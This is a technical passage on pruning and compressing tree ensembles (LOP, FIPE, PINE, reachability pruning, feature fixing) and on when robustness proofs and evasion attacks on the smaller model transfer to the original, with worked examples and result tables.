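| Model and size | Rank, ForestPrune | Rank, LOP | Largest loss, ForestPrune | Largest loss, LOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 10 KB | 4.67 | 3.86 | 12 | 6 |
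| Forest, 100 KB | 4.22 | 4.72 | 7 | 4 |
| Boosted, 10 KB | 5.28 | 3.67 | 7 | 3 |
| Boosted, 100 KB | 2.64 | 3.94 | 1 | 2 |

LOP does better than ForestPrune when the model has to be very small, but ForestPrune ranks higher at 100 kilobytes. Heavy compression could help verification most, which favours LOP, but it can also reduce predictive performance by well over half a point. On Magic, a classification dataset, LOP reduced the forest's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.82 at 10 kilobytes. The losses were sometimes larger for regression. On a concrete-strength dataset, the share of variation that the forest explained fell from 0.91 to 0.74.

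LOP also failed to produce a forest within either size limit on two regression datasets, Bike and Diamonds, and it ran out of time on Diamonds when pruning boosted ensembles.

Vu and Watson's own method, SCATE, had the best average rank in all four comparisons. But it replaces the ensemble with a small neural network, so verifiers for trees no longer work on the result, and Vu and Watson acknowledge that this gives up the advantages of trees for formal verification. A developer who compresses a model to verify it therefore has a reason to choose pruning, even if another kind of compression preserves more accuracy.

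### How much faster is verification?

Devos and colleagues name verification as a main reason for compressing ensembles. They list it first among the problems with large models in their slides, and note in their abstract that verification time is often exponential in the ensemble's size. But the results in the slides cover only size and predictive performance, not verification times or robustness scores. Vu and Watson did not test verification either.

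*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* provides the closest measurements. It reports verification times for random forests trained with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. For each forest, the researchers searched for the L∞ budget at which an attacker could fool the model on about 10% of the test instances it normally classified correctly. They ran the checks with the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues and recorded the total solving time.

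Verification time grew exponentially, or at least as a large polynomial, with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, with the largest speedups on the datasets that were hardest to verify. This fits the earlier SILVA results.

These forests were small from the start, and pruned ensembles may behave differently, so LOP's 50-fold compression would not necessarily save even more. LOP removes the subtrees that matter least to the score. A verifier such as Veritas, which uses bounds on the score to guide its search, may already spend little time on those subtrees. The remaining leaves could therefore be harder to search than an equal number of leaves from an ordinary ensemble. On the other hand, many small contributions can loosen the bounds, so removing them could help more than expected from the reduction in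 leaves alone. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run the same verifier on the same instances before and after pruning.

Compression also takes time, but a developer needs to do it only once for each model. Even slow compression could save time overall if it speeds up thousands of later checks.

LOP also affects which verifiers a developer can use. It gives the leaves of a random forest new scores, which turns a majority-vote forest into an ensemble that adds up scores. CARVE cannot verify such an ensemble, but general verifiers for boosted ensembles can. A large-spread boosted ensemble stays large-spread after pruning, because LOP removes thresholds but never moves them, so thresholds in different trees get no closer together. A developer could therefore prune such an ensemble to save memory and still verify it with CARVE-GBM.

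### Does pruning change robustness?

Pruning can change which instances a model is robust on, even when it doesn't change the model's predictions on the original instances. In the two-tree example, suppose an attacker has an L∞ budget of 2.5.

| Instance | True class | Values of x₂ the attacker can reach | Original ensemble | Pruned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 3) | −1 | 0.5 to 5.5 | not robust | robust |
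| (14, 8) | +1 | 5.5 to 10.5 | robust | not robust |

The original ensemble predicts +1 when x₁ is above 10 and x₂ is above 5. The pruned one predicts +1 only when x₂ is above 6. This moves the boundary away from the first instance and towards the second, so the first becomes robust and the second stops being robust. Both ensembles are robust on the other two training instances, so the robustness score is 75% before and after pruning.

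On real data, the evidence on size and robustness comes from models trained at different sizes, and it is mixed. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* finds that deeper forests were often easier to attack. On three larger or more complex datasets, the budget needed to fool the forest on 10% of instances tended to fall as the trees became deeper, but on Ionosphere, a small dataset, there was no clear pattern. The number of trees had little or no effect once there were enough of them.

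These results suggest that removing the lower parts of trees might make a forest more robust. But Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary boosted stumps were often less robust than their deeper trees, and the large-spread boosted ensembles that were less robust than ordinary ones were also noticeably smaller. Forests and boosted ensembles may differ here because they combine their trees differently, but none of these experiments tested that.

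LOP's objective does not include an attacker, so it does not penalize a loss of robustness. LOP already limits the loss of performance, and a developer could add a similar limit for robustness. This would require verifying candidate models on the validation data, which becomes more practical as the models shrink. If the original ensemble is too slow to verify exactly, the developer could instead set a minimum robustness score for the pruned model.

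## When does a proof about a smaller model hold for the original?

A robustness proof covers only the model that the verifier checked. If a developer prunes an ensemble, for example with LOP, and deploys the smaller model, the proof covers the model in use. Some developers have to keep the original, perhaps because other software depends on its exact predictions. They can still verify a smaller model instead if they also show that it makes the same predictions as the original on every input the proof covers.

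For a robustness proof to carry over to the original model, the two models have to agree on every input the attacker can reach. Let f be the original model, g the smaller one, and B the perturbation ball, which contains an input and all its permitted perturbed versions. If g(z) = y and f(z) = g(z) for every z in B, where y is a label, then f(z) = y for every z in B. If f and g don't agree throughout B, f may be fragile even though g is robust.

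Agreement on training or test data does not establish the second condition. In the previous section's two-tree example, the original and pruned ensembles agree on all four training instances, but the original is not robust on one of them, while the pruned ensemble is.

Attacks are easier to carry over to the original model than proofs. If a verifier finds an attack on the smaller model, the developer can run the original on that one input to check whether the attack works there too. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so the developer needs an argument that the proven property also holds for the original on all of them.

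### Pruning that never changes a prediction

Emine, Forel and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, present a pruning method called FIPE that keeps the ensemble functionally identical, so it predicts the same class as the original on every possible input. FIPE removes whole trees and gives the remaining ones new weights. If hₘ,c(x) is tree m's score for class c and wₘ is the tree's weight, the ensemble predicts the class c with the largest total

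Σₘ wₘ · hₘ,c(x).

A tree with a weight of zero drops out. The goal is to find the smallest number of nonzero weights that leaves every prediction unchanged, a problem that Emine and colleagues prove is NP-hard. FIPE approaches it in rounds:

1. It starts with a finite set of inputs and records the original ensemble's prediction for each.
2. It finds weights that reproduce all these predictions with few trees.
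3. A solver searches the entire input space for an input on which the reweighted ensemble and the original disagree.
4. If the solver finds such inputs, FIPE adds them to the set and returns to step 2. If the solver proves that none exist, FIPE stops.

In step 2, the weights must satisfy a constraint for every input xᵢ in the set. If the original predicts class y for xᵢ, then for every other class c,

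Σₘ wₘ · (hₘ,y(xᵢ) − hₘ,c(xᵢ)) ≥ 1.

Any positive number could replace the 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes no prediction. One version of FIPE minimises the number of trees with nonzero weights, which is a combinatorial problem that is slow to solve. The other minimises the sum of the weights, which is a linear program and much faster to solve. The second version may keep more trees than necessary, but it satisfies the same constraints.

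Step 3 uses a mixed-integer program much like the one Kantchelian and colleagues use to find attacks. For each pair of classes y and c, it maximises the reweighted ensemble's score for c minus its score for y over the inputs that the original assigns to y. If the maximum is positive, the two models disagree on the input that attains it.

The loop always ends because the thresholds divide the input space into finitely many cells, and neither model's prediction changes within a cell. Each disagreement adds a new cell to the set, and all later weights have to be right on that cell.

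### An example with three trees

Suppose three trees with equal votes all test one feature, x. Trees A, B and C vote +1 if x is above 3, 5 and 8 respectively, and −1 otherwise. FIPE starts with the inputs 2 and 9.

| Round | Inputs in the set | Tree kept | Disagreement the solver finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9 | A | at 4, the forest predicts −1 and A predicts +1 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 9 | C | at 6.5, the forest predicts +1 and C predicts −1 |
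| 3 | 2, 4, 6.5, 9 | B | none |

Any of the three trees would fit the two inputs in the first round, so the choice of A is arbitrary. By the third round, only B fits. The forest predicts +1 exactly when at least two trees do, which happens when x is above 5, so B alone is functionally identical to the forest.

A proof about B now also holds for the forest. With an input of 7 and a budget of 1.5, the attacker can change the input to any value from 5.5 to 8.5. B predicts +1 throughout this range, so the forest does too, even though the attacker can change the vote of tree C.

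### What carries over from a functionally identical model

If two models predict the same class on every input, they are robust on the same instances for every norm and budget. They also have the same robustness score and the same distance from each input to its nearest attack.

Their scores may differ, however. In an ensemble of 200 trees trained on FICO, a credit dataset, FIPE raised the weight of one late tree from about 30 to about 1,300. So a proof that limits how far an attacker can lower a spam score, like those in earlier sections, doesn't carry over to the original. As with LOP, the reweighting also rules out CARVE for majority-vote forests.

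Exact ties are another exception. The solver checks only inputs where the original's predicted class leads by at least a small margin, and it reports a disagreement only if another class scores strictly higher in the pruned model, so the two models could still differ on inputs where either has a tie. If the verifier counts every tie in the pruned model as a successful attack, only ties in the original remain uncovered.

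### How many trees FIPE removes

Emine and colleagues tested FIPE mainly on AdaBoost, an older boosting method in which each tree has a weighted vote. The table gives results for the faster version of FIPE on six of their 11 datasets, averaged over five data splits.

| Dataset | Features | Trees kept out of 100 | Trees kept out of 1,000 | Pruning time for 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 44 seconds |
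| COMPAS | 12 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 10 minutes |
| FICO | 17 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 24 minutes |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 26.4 | 45.4 | 15 minutes |
| Spambase | 57 | 42.2 | 147.8 | 5.3 hours |
| House-16H | 16 | 55.4 | 150.6 | 7.5 hours |

Across all 11 datasets, FIPE kept an average of 28 trees out of 100 and 79 out of 1,000. For ensembles of 50 trees, minimising the sum of the weights gave the same average size as minimising the number of trees on every dataset except Seeds, where it kept one more tree. On Ionosphere, minimising the sum of the weights took 132 seconds, while minimising the number of trees took 4,475.

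Emine and colleagues also ran other methods that select whole trees, setting each to keep as many trees as FIPE did. For ensembles of 100 trees, the two best of these methods matched the original on only about 87.5% of test instances, and their accuracy was four to five percentage points lower.

Some of the reductions may be less useful for verification than they look. FICO has 17 features and COMPAS has 12, all of them yes-or-no, and FIPE kept about one tree per feature regardless of the ensemble's original size. One would expect this if the trees were stumps, the default for AdaBoost in scikit-learn, the library Emine and colleagues used. Seventeen yes-or-no features allow only 17 different comparisons, so most of the 1,000 trees would repeat the same comparisons. But boosted stumps are easy to verify under L∞ even without pruning.

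FIPE removes far fewer trees when the trees are slightly deeper. Yajima and Matsui ran it on XGBoost models with 30 trees of depth 2, using 12 datasets. It removed about 35% of the trees on average, but only 6% on JM1, a dataset of software defects. On Spambase, it took almost 15 minutes and removed only 3%.

Proving equivalence itself takes a lot of computation. FIPE's search for a disagreement has to consider every leaf of the original ensemble, which a robustness check does not, so one search can be harder than one robustness check. FIPE needed about 170 searches for the House-16H ensemble of 1,000 trees. The developer only has to do this once per model, so it could save time overall if many thousands of checks follow. However, Emine and colleagues aimed to save memory and prediction time, and did not report how much faster verification became.

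They describe *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal et al., 2020) as the closest earlier work. Its method turns a whole ensemble into a single decision tree with identical predictions. A verifier can check a single tree in linear time, which would solve the verification problem, but building the tree takes a lot of computation and its size can grow exponentially.

### Agreement on typical inputs only

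FIPE has to preserve predictions even on inputs that could never occur. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Yajima and Matsui found one such input, with both "no prior offences" and "more than three prior offences" marked as true. Their method, PINE, runs the same loop as FIPE but restricts the solver's search for disagreements to a region of typical inputs.

PINE defines this region in three steps:

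1. It divides the range of each continuous feature into a few bins, normally four, and estimates how likely each combination of bins is. It uses a Chow–Liu tree, a simple probability model in which each feature depends directly on at most one other.
2. It gives every input x the score s(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated probability of the input's combination of bins. Unusual inputs have high scores.
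3. It computes the scores of n calibration inputs, which it has kept separate from the training data, and sorts them from lowest to highest. The cutoff τ is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is a number the developer chooses. The region contains every input whose score is at most τ.

For example, with 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. This procedure, called split conformal calibration, guarantees that a new input from the same source as the calibration data falls in the region with probability at least 1 − α, even if the Chow–Liu tree describes the data badly. Since the pruned model and the original agree everywhere in the region, they agree on a new input with at least that probability.

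The guarantee's probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so coverage may be lower with an unlucky calibration set. The guarantee may also weaken if the data change over time. The solver has to finish its search, because running out of time without finding a disagreement doesn't prove that none exists. Every search finished in Yajima and Matsui's main experiments.

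The next table gives averages over the 12 datasets for XGBoost models with 30 trees of depth 2, including fidelity (agreement with the original) on test inputs.

| Method | Trees removed | Fidelity | Guaranteed probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPE | 35% | 100% | every input |
| PINE, α = 0.05 | 44.6% | 99.96% | 95% |
| PINE, α = 0.8 | 67.8% | 99.15% | 20% |

The observed fidelity is much higher than the guaranteed minimum because the two models usually agree outside the region too. PINE was less effective with deeper trees. In a separate test with 30 trees and α = 0.8, the average share of trees removed fell from 67% at depth 2 to 34% at depth 5, and on half the datasets PINE removed almost no trees at depth 5. The average running time rose from about 4 seconds to more than 15 minutes.

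### When the perturbation ball leaves the region

PINE's guarantee covers a new input drawn from the same source as the calibration data. An attacker instead looks for the worst input within reach, which may well be unusual for that source. A proof about the pruned model can then be wrong about the original.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, usually rise and fall together. PINE splits each into a low and a high bin at 10.

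| Bins of x₁ and x₂ | Probability | Score s | In the region for α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 48% | 0.73 | yes |
| high, high | 48% | 0.73 | yes |
| low, high | 2% | 3.91 | no |
| high, low | 2% | 3.91 | no |

The two common combinations cover 96% of inputs, so with enough calibration data the cutoff is 0.73 and the region contains only these two.

The original ensemble has two trees and predicts +1 if the total score is positive and −1 otherwise. Tree A returns −1 if x₁ is at most 10 and −3 otherwise. Tree B returns −2 if x₂ is at most 10 and +2 otherwise. The total is positive only when x₁ is at most 10 and x₂ is above 10, where it is −1 + 2 = 1. Within the region, the ensemble always predicts −1, so PINE can remove tree B and keep tree A, which predicts −1 everywhere because both of its scores are negative.

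The input (9, 9) has true class −1. Under an L∞ budget of 2, the pruned model is robust on this input, as it is on every input of class −1, but an attacker can change the original's prediction by raising x₂ from 9 to 10.5. PINE's guarantee still holds, because the models disagree on only 2% of inputs. However, the ball around (9, 9) contains some of those inputs, so the proof of robustness doesn't transfer to the original.

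Whether a proof transfers depends on how much of the ball lies inside the region:

- If the whole ball lies inside, the proof transfers completely.
- If only part of it does, the original is safe on that part, and the developer still has to check the rest.

Balls that reach into several combinations of bins are probably common. Suppose that features are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, with bin edges at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With a budget of 0.015, the chance that an attacker can push a given feature across an edge is 3 × 0.03 = 9%. With eight features, the attacker can push at least one across an edge for 53% of inputs. With 57 features, as in Spambase, this rises to 99.5%. The neighbouring combination may also be typical, so crossing an edge doesn't always mean leaving the region. But an L∞ attacker can push several features across edges at once, which makes unusual combinations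 more likely.

A developer could test whether a ball stays inside the region by computing the highest score s that an attacker can reach. Under L∞, the attacker can choose each feature's bin independently, and each term in the score involves at most two features, which are connected in the Chow–Liu tree. Dynamic programming along that tree would therefore find the maximum quickly. With 57 features and four bins, it would compare at most 56 × 16 = 896 pairs of bins. If the maximum is at most τ, the proof also holds for the original model. Passing the test is enough for L1 and L2 too, because their balls lie inside the L∞ ball with the same budget. Yajima and Matsui do not propose this test, which is an inference from how PINE defines its region.

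### Removing leaves that one attacker cannot reach

To verify one input, a developer needs the smaller model to agree with the original only inside that input's ball. A program can ensure this agreement with very little computation by removing every leaf that no permitted perturbation reaches.

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a verifier called VeriGB that uses this kind of pruning. VeriGB turns the ensemble and the attacker's limits into a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when an attack exists. It leaves out every leaf whose path conditions contradict those limits, then passes the shortened formula to an SMT solver, a general program that decides whether logical formulas with numerical constraints can be satisfied. Einziger and colleagues prove that the shortened formula is satisfiable if and only if the full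 one is.

VeriGB can identify these leaves without calling the solver. Under L∞, it keeps a leaf only if the attacker can meet each condition on its path by changing the feature it tests by no more than the budget. Under L1, it adds up the changes the path requires and removes the leaf if the sum is over the budget.

For example, the four leaves of the first section's small tree lie at L∞ distances of 2, 2, 0 and just over 4 from the input (12, 7). With an L∞ budget of 2, a verifier can remove only the last leaf. The L1 distances are 4, 2, 0 and just over 4, so with an L1 budget of 2, only the second and third leaves remain. Both have the class +1, which proves without any search that the tree is robust.

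No input in the ball reaches a leaf that this pruning removes, so the reduced model returns the same score and class as the original throughout the ball. Robustness proofs, attacks and score bounds found on the reduced model therefore also hold for the original. But the reduced model is valid only for this input, norm and budget, so the verifier has to prune the original again for each new query.

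Devos and colleagues apply the same idea to any question that an SMT solver can handle. If a question concerns only people aged 32 or older, for example, their verifier removes the branch for people under 23. They tested this on 50 questions about handwritten digits in which each pixel could change by a limited amount. Pruning removed an average of 80% of the ensemble's roughly 5,000 leaves.

Reducing 50 trees from 100 leaves each to 20 cuts the number of leaf combinations from 10¹⁰⁰ to about 10⁶⁵. That is still a large number, but the SMT solver could handle the reduced digit problems easily. In a second test, about which words raise the predicted view count of a YouTube video, the questions restricted the input much less. Even with pruning, some of them ran out of time until Devos and colleagues also split the input space into smaller parts.

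Verifiers for tree ensembles commonly ignore unreachable leaves, so the running times in earlier sections often already include this speedup. This may limit how much more time permanent pruning saves. If LOP removes a leaf that most attackers could not have reached, most robustness checks will not run faster.

### Fixing features across many queries

Robustness checks usually test the same ensemble on thousands of different inputs. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that successful attacks on an ensemble tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 attacks each on a digit dataset and a spam dataset. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

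Their method uses the first few hundred inputs to find these features. It counts how often attacks change each feature and starts with the 5% changed most often. It then tests on 100 inputs whether attacks restricted to these features succeed often enough to give 90% confidence that the restricted search misses an attack on fewer than a quarter of the inputs. If the test fails, the method tries 10%, 20% and 30% of the features in turn, and uses 40% if those fail too.

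For every later input, the method fixes all other features at their original values and simplifies the trees accordingly. Suppose a tree compares a person's height with 200 and then, for people below 200, compares their age with 50. If the method fixes the age at 55, the second comparison always has the same outcome, so the method can delete it and the branch for people under 50.

Fixing features removes more branches than reachability pruning does. An attacker with a budget of 10 could lower the age from 55 to 45 and reach the deleted branch. The reduced model agrees with the original only on the part of the ball where the fixed features keep their values.

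### What a failed search proves

A search of the reduced model can end in three ways:

| Result on the reduced model | What it proves about the original |
|---|---|
| The search finds an attack | The same attack works on the original |
| The search proves that no attack exists | No attack works that changes only the selected features |
| The search runs out of time | Nothing |

The first result also holds for the original model because the attack does not change the fixed features. The perturbed input therefore never reaches a deleted branch, so both models give it the same score.

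The second result is a valid proof against an attacker who can change only the selected features. If the real attacker can also change the fixed features, an attack might still succeed.

Cascioli and colleagues offer two ways to use the method. The pruned mode searches only the reduced model, so it will miss some attacks. The mixed mode searches the reduced model first, then searches the full model if the first search finds no attack or runs out of time. The reduced search is limited to one second for the mixed-integer program and a tenth of a second for Veritas, while the full search has a minute. The mixed mode finds an attack whenever the full search would have found one, so it gives the same robustness score. However, the attack it returns may not be the nearest, so it can overestimate the average distance to the nearest attack.

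Averaged over ten datasets, three kinds of ensemble and two verifiers, the pruned mode was nine times as fast as the full search and the mixed mode four times as fast. The pruned mode found an attack for 90% of the inputs that had one. The mixed mode had to return to the full model for 10.5% of inputs.

The speedup on a single dataset can vary considerably. The next table gives the time Veritas needed for 10,000 inputs from the 101-feature Vehicle dataset on an XGBoost model of 50 trees. The first row comes from the preprint by Cascioli and colleagues and the second from the published version.

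| | Full search | Pruned mode | Mixed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 12 minutes | 36 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| Published version | 19.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 10 minutes |

In the published version, the mixed mode returned to the full model for only 14% of the inputs, but these were evidently harder than average and took up most of its running time.

These results measure how quickly the method finds attacks, not how quickly it proves robustness. In the published Vehicle experiment, almost every input had an attack, including nearly all of those that needed the full search. On a robust input, the reduced search cannot find an attack, so the mixed mode must search the full model as well. Suppose a model is robust on 94% of inputs, like the large-spread forest for digits, and the reduced search takes a tenth as long as the full one. If all inputs are equally hard, the mixed mode takes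 at least 0.1 + 0.94 = 1.04 times as long as the full search alone. Fixing features therefore helps most with fragile models, and for robust ones a developer might as well start with the full search.

### Where the models agree and what transfers

The table lists the methods by where their smaller model is certain to agree with the original.

| Method | Where agreement is certain | What transfers to the original |
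|---|---|---|
| LOP | nowhere in general | no proofs |
| FIPE | all inputs, apart from possible ties | robustness proofs and attacks, but not limits on the score |
| PINE | the region of typical inputs | robustness proofs if the whole ball lies in the region, and attacks inside the region |
| Removing unreachable leaves | the ball around one input | every result about that ball, including limits on the score |
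| Fixing features | the part of the ball where the fixed features keep their values | attacks, and proofs against attackers who can change only the other features |
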